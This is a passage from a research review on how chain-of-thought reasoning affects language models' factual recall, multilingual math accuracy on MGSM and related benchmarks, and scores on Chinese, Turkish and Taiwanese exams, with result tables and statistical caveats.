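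Hard questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples of reasoning on the same question. Samples with false facts still ended in a correct answer less often. This is still a correlation, because a model already likely to give a wrong answer may generate false facts that support it. The researchers estimated that using only reasoning whose facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

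Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a collection of general trivia questions. The table shows percentages of all questions:

| Parameters | Right with reasoning off | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
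|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

The net gain was about 4 to 7 points. Some of the changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs. When a right answer became wrong, the reasoning often contained doubts such as "Hmm, not sure".

Making a model reason for longer does little to help it recall facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* covers 14 reasoning-trained models. The accuracy of one of them, o4-mini, barely changed when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Several models gave more wrong answers after longer reasoning because they declined fewer questions. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined when it reasoned for less time.

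The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the limit. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, can't be inferred from other facts. More computation by the same model can't add information about such a fact, although it may help the model retrieve what it has already stored.

### Stored facts that a model cannot retrieve

A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact or that it failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. The study shares two authors with *Thinking to Recall*. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking each question eight times.

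The researchers could not look inside commercial models, so they counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in a context like the one in which it had probably learned it. For example, to test whether a model had stored the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money, they gave it the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. In a second version, they followed the same opening with a question about the bassist. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right in either version. They turned reasoning off so that the model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored.

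The test for knowing a fact is stricter. The model must answer four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, in different wordings, and more than half of its answers must be right on all four. The results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts, were:

| Model | Stored | Stored and known without reasoning | Stored and known only with reasoning | Stored but not known | Recovered by reasoning |
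|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how many of the stored facts that the model did not know directly became known with reasoning. For GPT-5, that is 21.5 out of 33.7. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 are not trained to reason, so the researchers gave them a chain-of-thought prompt.

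Across the seven reasoning-trained models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. If they mostly inferred their answers from other knowledge, it should matter less whether they had stored the fact itself. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

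The recovery rates also look somewhat better than what a user would experience, because they leave out facts that a model got right without reasoning but wrong after reasoning. And because the model must answer all four questions about a fact correctly, reasoning may have fixed only one answer for a "recovered" fact.

### Step-by-step cues and training on trivia

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether reasoning-trained models already reason about facts as well as they can. They added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four such models. They tested recall on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and compared the results with those on MATH. For three of the models, they also suppressed reasoning by making the model start with an empty reasoning block.

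| Model | Condition | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | No reasoning | 45.2% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| | Reasoning | 60.1% | 30.7% | 80.9% |
| | Reasoning with cue | 61.2% | 32.0% | 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | No reasoning | 41.4% | 23.1% | 71.6% |
| | Reasoning | 55.1% | 28.0% | 85.8% |
| | Reasoning with cue | 56.1% | 28.7% | 84.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No reasoning | 11.8% | 6.8% | 65.5% |
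| | Reasoning | 12.7% | 7.4% | 64.9% |
| | Reasoning with cue | 12.8% | 7.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning | 90.8% | 57.0% | 90.4% |
| | Reasoning with cue | 91.5% | 58.1% | 91.6% |

The cue raised recall in all four models, by an average of 0.8 points, and lowered MATH accuracy in three. This is weak evidence that the older pattern, in which mathematics gained most, has reversed. Only Olmo's drop on MATH was statistically significant, and GPT-5.2 improved significantly.

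The effect of the cue also differs from the older CoT gain, since the models reason with or without it. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 55 points on MATH, 15 on TriviaQA and 6 on Natural Questions, the familiar pattern of larger gains on math than on factual recall. Olmo gained about 14 points on both MATH and TriviaQA, but it scored 71.6% on MATH without reasoning, which suggests that it may have worked through many problems in the answer itself.

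Ma and Hewitt concluded that training on mathematics and code had not taught the models to reason about facts as well as they could. They therefore trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers but not any particular way of reasoning. Accuracy with reasoning rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA and from 71.5% to 74.5% on StrategyQA. The increase on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not significant. Training the model on its own successful reasoning helped much less, raising TriviaQA accuracy to 63.8%.

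The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer but not obviously better. It often just reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and ended with "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling".

The improvement may therefore have little to do with reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three ordinary models, which had to answer without written steps. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points, for example from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, even though the researchers had removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions. With 256 attempts per question, the original models came much closer to the trained ones, so training had mainly made the models more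 likely to give answers they could already give. The same could be true of much of Ma and Hewitt's gain, because they tested the trained model only with reasoning on.

### Why earlier studies found so little

Researchers now draw many answers to each question, but this can't explain why earlier prompted models gained so little from reasoning compared with the larger gains in 2026. Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of repeated sampling by plotting pass@k from one sample to 100. Reasoning improves even single answers, though the benefit is often larger with many samples.

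Difficulty may matter too, since many of the new tests use obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Among the facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points from 63.3% for the rarely visited pages, and by 11.3 points from 84.6% for the popular ones. The rare facts gained more points because the model failed on more of them without reasoning, but reasoning fixed a smaller share of those failures, about 55% compared with 73% for the popular facts.

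Differences in room for improvement don't fully explain why reasoning helped more in the new results than in the old ones. Sprague and colleagues' models scored 73.3% on knowledge tests when answering directly, and reasoning added 4.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro recalled a similar share of the Wikipedia facts without reasoning, and reasoning added about 15 points, before subtracting any facts it recalled only without reasoning. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

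The older knowledge tests were also multiple-choice, which may hide recall failures because the right answer is among the options. Calderon and colleagues found indirect support for this. Without answer options, most models did worse on reversed questions, such as asking for the band when the article leads from the band to the bassist. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With four options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. These results are for models without reasoning, so a direct test would compare the gain from reasoning on the same facts with and without answer options.

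Training to reason has the strongest support. Calderon and colleagues found that six models given a chain-of-thought prompt recovered between 4% and 34% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, well below the range for reasoning-trained models. The prompt made three Gemma 3 models more likely to give at least one right answer out of eight, but less likely to be right most of the time. Reasoning-trained models generally improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues likewise found that chain-of-thought prompts helped three models not trained to reason only inconsistently. The questions were open-ended, so an open format alone is evidently not enough to produce a reliable gain.

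The reasoning-trained models also differ from the others in size, training data and developer, and Calderon and colleagues call the pattern suggestive rather than conclusive. A better test would measure one model's recall with and without written steps, both before and after it was trained to reason.

### Recall outside English

Gekhman and colleagues, Calderon and colleagues, and Ma and Hewitt all used English questions. *KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tested recall with 938 short questions about Korean culture. In Korean, reasoning raised the accuracy of HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B, from the Korean company Naver, from 31.6% to 34.0%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 10.5% to 12.5%. It lowered the accuracy of EXAONE 4.0 32B, another Korean model, from 17.2% to 16.1%. The study did not include the filler or related-facts experiments, so it does not show whether the same mechanisms operate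 in Korean.

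## Does the gain in mathematics carry over to other languages?

Chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy in mathematics in most of the languages that researchers have tested, but the size of the gain depends on the model as well as the language. In 2022, one model gained almost 29 points in Bengali and another gained 2. There is little evidence on newer models, because most of the recent studies ask for written steps in every prompt and so report accuracy but not how much the steps improved it.

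### The same problems in eleven languages

The 2022 results come from *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, which introduced MGSM. This benchmark contains the first 250 problems in GSM8K's test set, in English and ten other languages (Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai). The professional translators were native speakers with at least two years' experience, and they signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. Another translator checked a random sample. The correct answers stayed in Arabic numerals, so the answer to a problem about the eggs Janet's ducks lay is written as 18 in every language.

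Because the problems are the same in every language, a smaller gain in Swahili can't be due to the Swahili problems needing fewer steps. This holds only if the translations are accurate, and later researchers found errors in some of them.

### Gains in 2022

The researchers tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters), both long since replaced. The prompts contained up to six exemplars in the language of the question. For direct answering, these exemplars showed only answers, which probably discouraged the models from reasoning when not asked to. Ariel and colleagues found that in much newer models, five such exemplars cut the share of long direct replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

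The table compares direct answering with native-language steps. The second column gives each language's share of PaLM's training text.

| Language | Share of text | GPT-3, direct → steps | GPT-3 gain | PaLM, direct → steps | PaLM gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.0% | 16.0 → 53.6 | +37.6 | 22.0 → 62.4 | +40.4 |
| German | 3.5% | 14.8 → 36.0 | +21.2 | 18.8 → 49.2 | +30.4 |
| French | 3.3% | 16.8 → 37.6 | +20.8 | 19.6 → 46.4 | +26.8 |
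| Spanish | 2.1% | 17.2 → 40.4 | +23.2 | 20.0 → 56.8 | +36.8 |
| Russian | 0.53% | 12.4 → 28.4 | +16.0 | 22.0 → 48.4 | +26.4 |
| Chinese | 0.40% | 18.0 → 40.0 | +22.0 | 19.2 → 46.8 | +27.6 |
| Japanese | 0.38% | 11.2 → 26.0 | +14.8 | 16.0 → 40.0 | +24.0 |
| Thai | 0.04% | 8.8 → 10.8 | +2.0 | 16.8 → 52.8 | +36.0 |
| Telugu | 0.02% | 0.8 → 0.4 | −0.4 | 17.6 → 45.6 | +28.0 |
| Bengali | 0.006% | 4.4 → 6.4 | +2.0 | 17.2 → 46.0 | +28.8 |
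| Swahili | 0.005% | 8.8 → 11.2 | +2.4 | 15.6 → 35.2 | +19.6 |

The two models gained similar amounts in English but very different amounts in the last four languages. PaLM gained an average of 28 points in those four, about the same as in the six languages from German to Japanese. GPT-3 gained about 20 points in those six languages but only 1.5 in the last four. GPT-3's loss in Telugu was a single problem, as it solved two of 250 with direct answering and one with steps.

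The gain was largest in English for both models. Some of the differences between languages could be due to chance, such as the one between PaLM's gains in English and Thai. But PaLM gained about 21 points less in Swahili than in English, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The difference also appears in the odds of a correct answer, which reasoning steps multiplied by 5.9 in English and 2.9 in Swahili for PaLM, and by 6.1 and 1.3 for GPT-3.

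The researchers could fit only one exemplar, instead of six, into GPT-3's prompts in Russian, Thai, Telugu and Bengali. GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens, and it split many non-Latin scripts into more tokens than English. This may have lowered some scores, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern, because GPT-3 gained 16 points in Russian with one exemplar and 2.4 in Swahili with six.

A weak command of the languages is a more likely explanation. GPT-3 solved 42.8% of the Telugu problems when Google Translate had first translated them into English, so it could do much of the arithmetic, but not in Telugu.

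### Model size and training text

The researchers also ran smaller versions of PaLM with native-language steps and six exemplars:

| Parameters | English | Average of six high-resource languages | Average of four low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 6.4% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 62 billion | 30.4% | 22.7% | 13.2% |
| 540 billion | 62.4% | 47.9% | 44.9% |

These figures are accuracies rather than gains, because the paper gives no scores for the smaller versions answering without steps. But a gain can't be larger than the accuracy with steps, so the smallest model gained at most about 6 points in English and 3 in the low-resource languages. The improvement in Swahili or Bengali did not require more text in those languages, because all three versions learned from the same amount of text in each language.

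The researchers described multilingual reasoning as an ability that emerges only in large models. Much smaller models can now do it. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) reported that Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, solved 85.2% of the Swahili problems in a corrected version of MGSM when it wrote out its steps.

The 2022 paper also concluded that the amount of training text in a language mattered surprisingly little. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM's accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower in the four low-resource languages than in the six high-resource ones, and it did about as well in Thai, Telugu and Bengali as in French, Japanese and Chinese.

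GPT-3's results don't fit this conclusion. Its accuracy with steps was 34.7% in the high-resource languages and 7.2% in the low-resource ones. Calculated from the table of gains, the rank correlation between a language's share of training text and its gain is about 0.8 for GPT-3 and 0.3 for PaLM. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the ten languages other than English by share and by gain gives the same order, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten languages and the shares describe PaLM's training text, not GPT-3's.

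With 62 billion parameters, PaLM was 9.5 points more accurate in the high-resource languages than in the low-resource ones, but with 540 billion the difference was only 3 points. The amount of text in a language evidently mattered in weaker models, and the 2022 claim holds only for the largest model in the study. Even in that model, the largest gain was in English, which had by far the most text.

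### Other tasks in the same study

The researchers tried chain-of-thought prompting on two tasks outside mathematics, with the steps in English. In XCOPA, the model chooses which of two events is the more likely cause or result of another. PaLM's average accuracy across 11 languages rose from 83.7% to 89.9%, and its accuracy in Swahili rose from 69.4% to 85.4%. In XL-WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. PaLM's average accuracy on this task fell from 66.7% to 63.2%. On MGSM, the mathematics benchmark, English steps raised PaLM's accuracy by about 32 points in the languages other than English.

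The larger gain in mathematics therefore appeared outside English too. Random guessing scores 50% on both of the other tasks, which makes their gains smaller, but correcting for it would only double XCOPA's gain from 6.2 points to 12.4. The tests cover different sets of languages, so this comparison is looser than one between subjects in a single language.

### What newer models gain

A few later studies include some form of direct answering. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani compared three prompts for Qwen3-32B in *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, a 2026 conference paper on educational data mining. One prompt asked for only the final answer, another for reasoning steps, and the third for a Python program whose output counted as the answer. The problems came from GSM8K, from SVAMP (another set of arithmetic word problems) and from CollegeMath, which draws on advanced textbooks. The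 researchers used the machine translation service DeepL to translate them into German, French and Luxembourgish, a low-resource language, then lightly corrected the translations.

| Test | Prompt | English | German | French | Luxembourgish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Direct answering | 78.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| | CoT | 87.5% | 71.2% | 69.1% | 51.5% |
| | Program | 69.3% | 70.3% | 68.5% | 44.7% |
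| SVAMP | Direct answering | 81.6% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 44.2% |
| | CoT | 87.0% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 68.6% |
| | Program | 66.2% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 64.6% |
| CollegeMath | Direct answering | 41.6% | 41.0% | 38.4% | 31.1% |
| | CoT | 38.2% | 40.0% | 39.9% | 35.6% |
| | Program | 56.6% | 48.7% | 51.9% | 42.1% |

Accuracy was lowest in Luxembourgish, but the CoT gain there was the largest on all three tests. On GSM8K it was 18.0 percentage points, against 9.4 in English, 6.4 in German and 2.2 in French. This reverses the 2022 pattern, in which English gained most. Part of the difference comes from Luxembourgish starting so much lower. CoT roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer on GSM8K in both English and Luxembourgish. On SVAMP, it multiplied the odds by 2.8 in Luxembourgish and 1.5 in English, so Luxembourgish gained more in both percentage points and odds.

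These gains don't come from the written steps alone. The CoT and program scores use the most common of five answers, while the direct scores appear to use a single answer. This kind of voting usually improves accuracy by itself, and it may help more in languages where the model's answers vary more.

The direct scores may also reflect some reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 78.1% on GSM8K in English when asked for only the answer. Its predecessor of the same size scored about 40% in Kurtulush's experiment, which cut direct answers short. The newer model may be better at mathematics, or it may have worked through many problems despite the instruction. If it did so less often in Luxembourgish, the gain there would look too large.

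The program prompt worked best on CollegeMath in all four languages. But on GSM8K in English, it scored 8.8 points below direct answering because the model sometimes failed to write Python as instructed or made syntax errors.

With one CoT answer per problem, the average GSM8K reply also took longer in Luxembourgish, at about 7.6 seconds compared with 5.7 in English. Luxembourgish replies used more tokens than English ones with every prompt.

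*Leveraging Large Language Models for Bengali Math Word Problem Solving* (2025) illustrates how a loosely worded baseline prompt can make the measured gain from CoT misleading. It used GSM8K problems that human translators had adapted for Bengali readers, for example by changing dollars to taka. The effect of its CoT prompts on accuracy ranged from −23 points for Llama 3 8B without exemplars to +9 for Llama 3.3 70B with five. But the standard prompt only told the model to find the solution, so the model could still write out steps. Without exemplars, the two Llama 3 models also answered the standard prompt in English and the CoT prompt in Bengali, so their apparent loss partly reflects the change of language.

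### Cutting the reasoning short

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, controlled the written steps more tightly. They had three reasoning-trained models write their reasoning on MGSM in the language of the question, then cut it off at different points, from the beginning to the end, and made the models answer at once. With no reasoning, accuracy was about 20% in English, French and Chinese. It rose steadily in every language as more of the reasoning remained.

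This is good evidence that reasoning-trained models still benefit from written steps in all 11 languages. How much they benefit is harder to compare across languages. The largest model's average score over the cutting points was 0.75 in English, 0.69 in Thai, 0.39 in Telugu and 0.38 in Swahili. Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on complete written reasoning in low-resource languages. But the average can also be low because the model solves fewer problems even with its full reasoning. Measuring the gain in each language would require comparing the two ends of the curve instead of using its average.

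Early answers were less common on harder problems. On competition problems translated into the same languages, the largest model's average fell to 0.18 in English and 0.01 in Swahili.

### Tests that report only accuracy

Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting doesn't measure the gain from it, whether the comparison is between languages or subjects. A model that scores 99% with steps in both English and Swahili may have gained more in Swahili, if its direct answers were less accurate there.

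Peter and colleagues fixed errors in MGSM's questions and in the way a program read the answers. GPT-5 then scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in Swahili, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.6% and 99.2%. The results show that the strongest models can solve grade-school problems almost equally well in all 11 languages. Because every prompt asked for reasoning steps, the results do not show whether writing those steps helps equally in each language.

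Results are less even in African languages that MGSM left out. AfriMGSM, part of *IrokoBench* (2024), extended the test to many of them. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o scored 84.0% in English and averaged 52.6% across 16 African languages, ranging from 8.8% in Ewe to 78.8% in Swahili.

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the original problems and on five versions of each with new numbers, averaging results over the five. The prompts asked for steps in English, and reasoning modes were off or at their lowest setting.

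| Model | Numbers | English | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Original | 98.0% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| | New | 94.4% | 93.0% | 83.2% | 83.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 | Original | 96.8% | 90.7% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 46.8% |
| | New | 92.8% | 87.7% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Original | 98.4% | 91.9% | 77.0% | 74.6% | 37.5% |
| | New | 93.8% | 88.1% | 68.1% | 69.3% | 31.3% |

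GPT-4o had scored 31.2% in Twi, so Gemini 3.0 Pro's 77.8% is a large improvement, although the prompts differed. All three models still did much worse in Twi than in English. Changing the numbers in the problems lowered every score in the table, perhaps because some of the original problems were in the models' training data or because the new calculations were harder.

Other tests go beyond grade-school problems. *PolyMath* (2025) covers 18 languages and weights its score by difficulty. According to *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025), it has 125 problems per language at each of four levels, the lowest of which draws on MGSM. GPT-4o translated the problems and experts corrected the translations. *PluraMath* (2026), which added five languages to *PolyMath*, still found mistranslations in the original test and wrong answers in its English version.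 *MMATH* (2025) covers ten languages with problems from sources such as AIME, an American competition for high-school students.

These harder tests leave more room for differences between languages than MGSM now does, but they need a direct-answer baseline to measure a CoT gain. *DeepSEA* (2026) found similar accuracy on MGSM with English steps and native-language steps, but comparing two kinds of written steps doesn't show how much either improves on direct answering.

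## Do exams written in Chinese, Korean and Turkish show the same difference between subjects?

The same difference mostly appears on school and professional exams in Chinese, Korean and Turkish, where chain-of-thought prompting usually helps more with mathematics and physical science than with history, literature or law. But the results are worse overall than in English. Outside mathematics and science, writing out steps often lowers accuracy instead of leaving it about the same, and in some weaker models it lowers accuracy in every subject.

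MGSM has the same problems in every language, but they are all mathematics. National exams cover many subjects and are written for native speakers, but a Turkish history exam and a Chinese one are different tests. It is therefore safer to compare the gains from chain-of-thought prompting between subjects within one exam than between countries.

### China's college entrance exam

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions from exams in English and Chinese. The exams include the SAT, an American college admission test, and the Gaokao, the college entrance exam that about 12 million Chinese students take each year. The researchers left out questions without a definite answer, such as essays.

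They compared direct answering with CoT twice, once zero-shot and once with five exemplars. The zero-shot version used the two-stage prompt of Kojima and colleagues. These are the results for GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced:

| Exam and subject | Questions | Zero-shot, direct → CoT | Gain | Five exemplars, direct → CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 220 | 64.6 → 95.0 | +30.4 | 71.8 → 89.6 | +17.8 |
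| SAT English | 206 | 88.8 → 85.9 | −2.9 | 88.8 → 85.9 | −2.9 |
| Gaokao mathematics, multiple-choice | 351 | 47.0 → 50.7 | +3.7 | 39.9 → 49.0 | +9.1 |
| Gaokao mathematics, fill-in | 118 | 16.1 → 15.3 | −0.8 | 11.0 → 16.1 | +5.1 |
| Gaokao physics | 200 | 39.0 → 45.5 | +6.5 | 43.5 → 54.5 | +11.0 |
| Gaokao chemistry | 207 | 51.7 → 52.2 | +0.5 | 54.6 → 54.1 | −0.5 |
| Gaokao biology | 210 | 75.7 → 71.9 | −3.8 | 80.0 → 72.9 | −7.1 |
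| Gaokao geography | 199 | 76.9 → 72.4 | −4.5 | 75.9 → 76.4 | +0.5 |
| Gaokao history | 243 | 77.4 → 76.5 | −0.9 | 77.8 → 78.2 | +0.4 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 246 | 53.3 → 44.7 | −8.6 | 61.4 → 51.6 | −9.8 |

With about 200 questions in a subject, chance alone could produce a change of 6 or 7 points, so the individual zero-shot gain in physics and losses in biology and geography are uncertain. To reduce this uncertainty, the next table pools the subject results into two groups, counting every question equally. The first group is mathematics, physics and chemistry, and the second is biology, geography, history and Chinese.

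| Model | Prompt | Mathematics, physics, chemistry | Biology, geography, history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | +3.0 | −4.5 |
| | Five exemplars | +6.7 | −4.1 |
| ChatGPT | Zero-shot | −3.6 | −7.4 |
| | Five exemplars | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | Zero-shot | −2.9 | −8.6 |
| | Five exemplars | +2.2 | −2.5 |

The first group did better in all six comparisons, though by only half a point in one. For GPT-4, the differences are about 7 and 11 points, and chance would rarely produce more than 5. The difference between subjects therefore appears in Chinese too, but it is much smaller than the 33 points between SAT mathematics and SAT English.

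A fourth model, the open-weight Vicuna-13B, does not fit the pattern. With zero-shot CoT it gained 6 points in history and lost about 1 point in multiple-choice mathematics. Most of its Gaokao scores were close to or below what guessing would give, so these changes are weak evidence about reasoning.

### One logic test in two languages

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the effect of CoT depends on the language. Their best evidence comes from LogiQA, a set of 651 logic questions from China's civil service exam, available in Chinese and in English translation. Because the questions are the same in both languages, subject matter can't explain any difference in the gain from CoT.

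| Model | Prompt | English, direct → CoT | Gain | Chinese, direct → CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zero-shot | 49.3 → 57.8 | +8.5 | 58.8 → 57.5 | −1.3 |
| | Five exemplars | 63.9 → 62.7 | −1.2 | 65.0 → 61.9 | −3.1 |
| ChatGPT | Zero-shot | 35.0 → 39.9 | +4.9 | 41.0 → 38.9 | −2.1 |
| | Five exemplars | 43.5 → 38.9 | −4.6 | 46.2 → 38.6 | −7.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | Zero-shot | 22.7 → 36.9 | +14.2 | 40.3 → 36.7 | −3.6 |
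| | Five exemplars | 43.5 → 37.5 | −6.0 | 43.2 → 40.0 | −3.2 |

Without exemplars, CoT raised all three models' scores in English and lowered them in Chinese. The effect differed because the models' direct answers were worse in English. Their scores with CoT were almost the same in the two languages (57.8% and 57.5% for GPT-4, for example).

That result is strange, especially for text-davinci-003, which scored 40.3% on the Chinese originals but 22.7% in English, no better than guessing among four options. Something about the English zero-shot prompt probably kept the model from giving a usable answer, since it is unlikely to have understood the questions so much better in Chinese. Five exemplars, which show the model what a reply should look like, raised its direct score in English to 43.5%, level with Chinese.

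Once the direct scores had recovered, CoT lowered accuracy in both languages for every model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT lost 2 to 3 points more in Chinese, while text-davinci-003 lost about 3 points more in English. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. LogiQA is therefore better evidence that CoT can appear to help when direct scores are low than that it works differently in Chinese, for which the evidence is weak.

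The losses with exemplars may have a separate cause, since faulty explanations in the LogiQA exemplars could have misled the models in both languages. The researchers had ChatGPT write those explanations from the questions and answers, whereas experts wrote the ones for the Gaokao and SAT.

### Mathematics in English and Chinese

The same paper reports that CoT helps on English mathematics exams and hurts on the Gaokao, but only ChatGPT without exemplars declined on both parts of the Gaokao, from 36.5% to 33.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 7.6% to 5.1% on fill-in questions. Without exemplars, GPT-4 improved on the multiple-choice part and answered one fewer of the 118 fill-in questions correctly. With exemplars, neither model declined on either part.

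GPT-4's zero-shot gain from CoT was far smaller on the multiple-choice part of Gaokao mathematics (3.7 points) than on SAT mathematics (30.4). The exams differ in difficulty as well as language. With CoT, GPT-4 answered 95% of the SAT questions correctly but only about half of the multiple-choice Gaokao questions. Written steps help a model carry out a calculation, but they may not help it find an approach to an unfamiliar problem. Difficulty seems to matter within English too, where GPT-4 gained 32.6 points on the algebra word problems of AQuA-RAT but 12.0 on the competition problems of MATH.

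MGSM is a fairer comparison. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the Chinese scores of GPT-3 and PaLM on it by more than 20 points each. These gains were smaller than in English but far larger than any model's gain on the Gaokao, so writing a question in Chinese evidently does not prevent a large gain.

### Stronger and weaker models

In Turkish, the strongest models show much the same difference between subjects as in English, while the weakest lose accuracy with CoT in almost every subject. Yüksel, Köksal and colleagues (2024) collected 10,032 questions for *TurkishMMLU* from a website that Turkey's education ministry runs for high-school students. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%. They compared direct answering with CoT on 900 questions, 100 from each of nine subjects. Both prompts had five exemplars, and the researchers wrote the step-by-step solutions themselves.

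The table shows accuracy with direct answering and with CoT for seven of the 16 models. Natural sciences are physics, chemistry and biology. The last column covers history, geography, philosophy, and religion and ethics.

| Model | Mathematics | Natural sciences | Turkish language and literature | Social sciences and humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 84.0 | 75.3 → 86.3 | 82.0 → 81.0 | 95.3 → 92.5 |
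| Claude 3 Opus | 59.0 → 74.0 | 71.7 → 77.0 | 77.0 → 76.0 | 90.3 → 88.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 → 75.0 | 70.3 → 75.3 | 67.0 → 69.0 | 86.5 → 85.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 42.0 → 57.0 | 56.7 → 62.0 | 57.0 → 53.0 | 84.3 → 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0 → 42.0 | 42.7 → 52.3 | 45.0 → 51.0 | 61.8 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29.0 → 39.0 | 52.7 → 42.7 | 63.0 → 48.0 | 79.8 → 68.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0 → 7.0 | 37.3 → 24.3 | 33.0 → 27.0 | 60.3 → 36.8 |

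The first four models gained 15 to 25 points in mathematics, too much to be luck even with 100 questions. The true gains may be larger, because many of the commercial models wrote out steps even when the exemplars showed only answers. The same four models gained 5 to 11 points in the natural sciences and lost a little in the social sciences and humanities.

Across 15 models, the average change with chain-of-thought prompting was +2.5 points in mathematics, −1.6 in natural sciences, −4.1 in Turkish language and literature, and −6.3 in social sciences and humanities. These averages exclude Gemini 1.5 Pro, which showed a spurious gain of 45 points because it used up its length limit solving the exemplars instead of answering the question. The change was more favorable in mathematics than in social sciences and humanities for 13 of the 15 models.

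Except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, every model that scored below 60% with direct answering did worse with CoT. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that these models have a limited ability to write and reason in Turkish. The scoring may also have favored direct answering. For open-weight models, the researchers took the most probable option as the direct answer, so every question received an answer. With CoT, a program had to find the answer in the model's text. Llama 3 8B scored 7% in mathematics with CoT, well below the score expected from guessing, which suggests that the program could not find an answer in many of its replies.

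On exams from Taiwan, models using CoT can do relatively well in mathematics and science even where CoT lowers accuracy. For *TMMLU+*, Tam, Pai and colleagues (2024) collected 22,690 questions in Traditional Chinese across 66 subjects. They tested three models with five exemplars, whose reasoning GPT-4 wrote and people checked.

| Subject group | Gemini Pro | Qwen-14B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
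| STEM | 45.6 → 46.4 | 46.4 → 40.1 | 42.8 → 30.2 |
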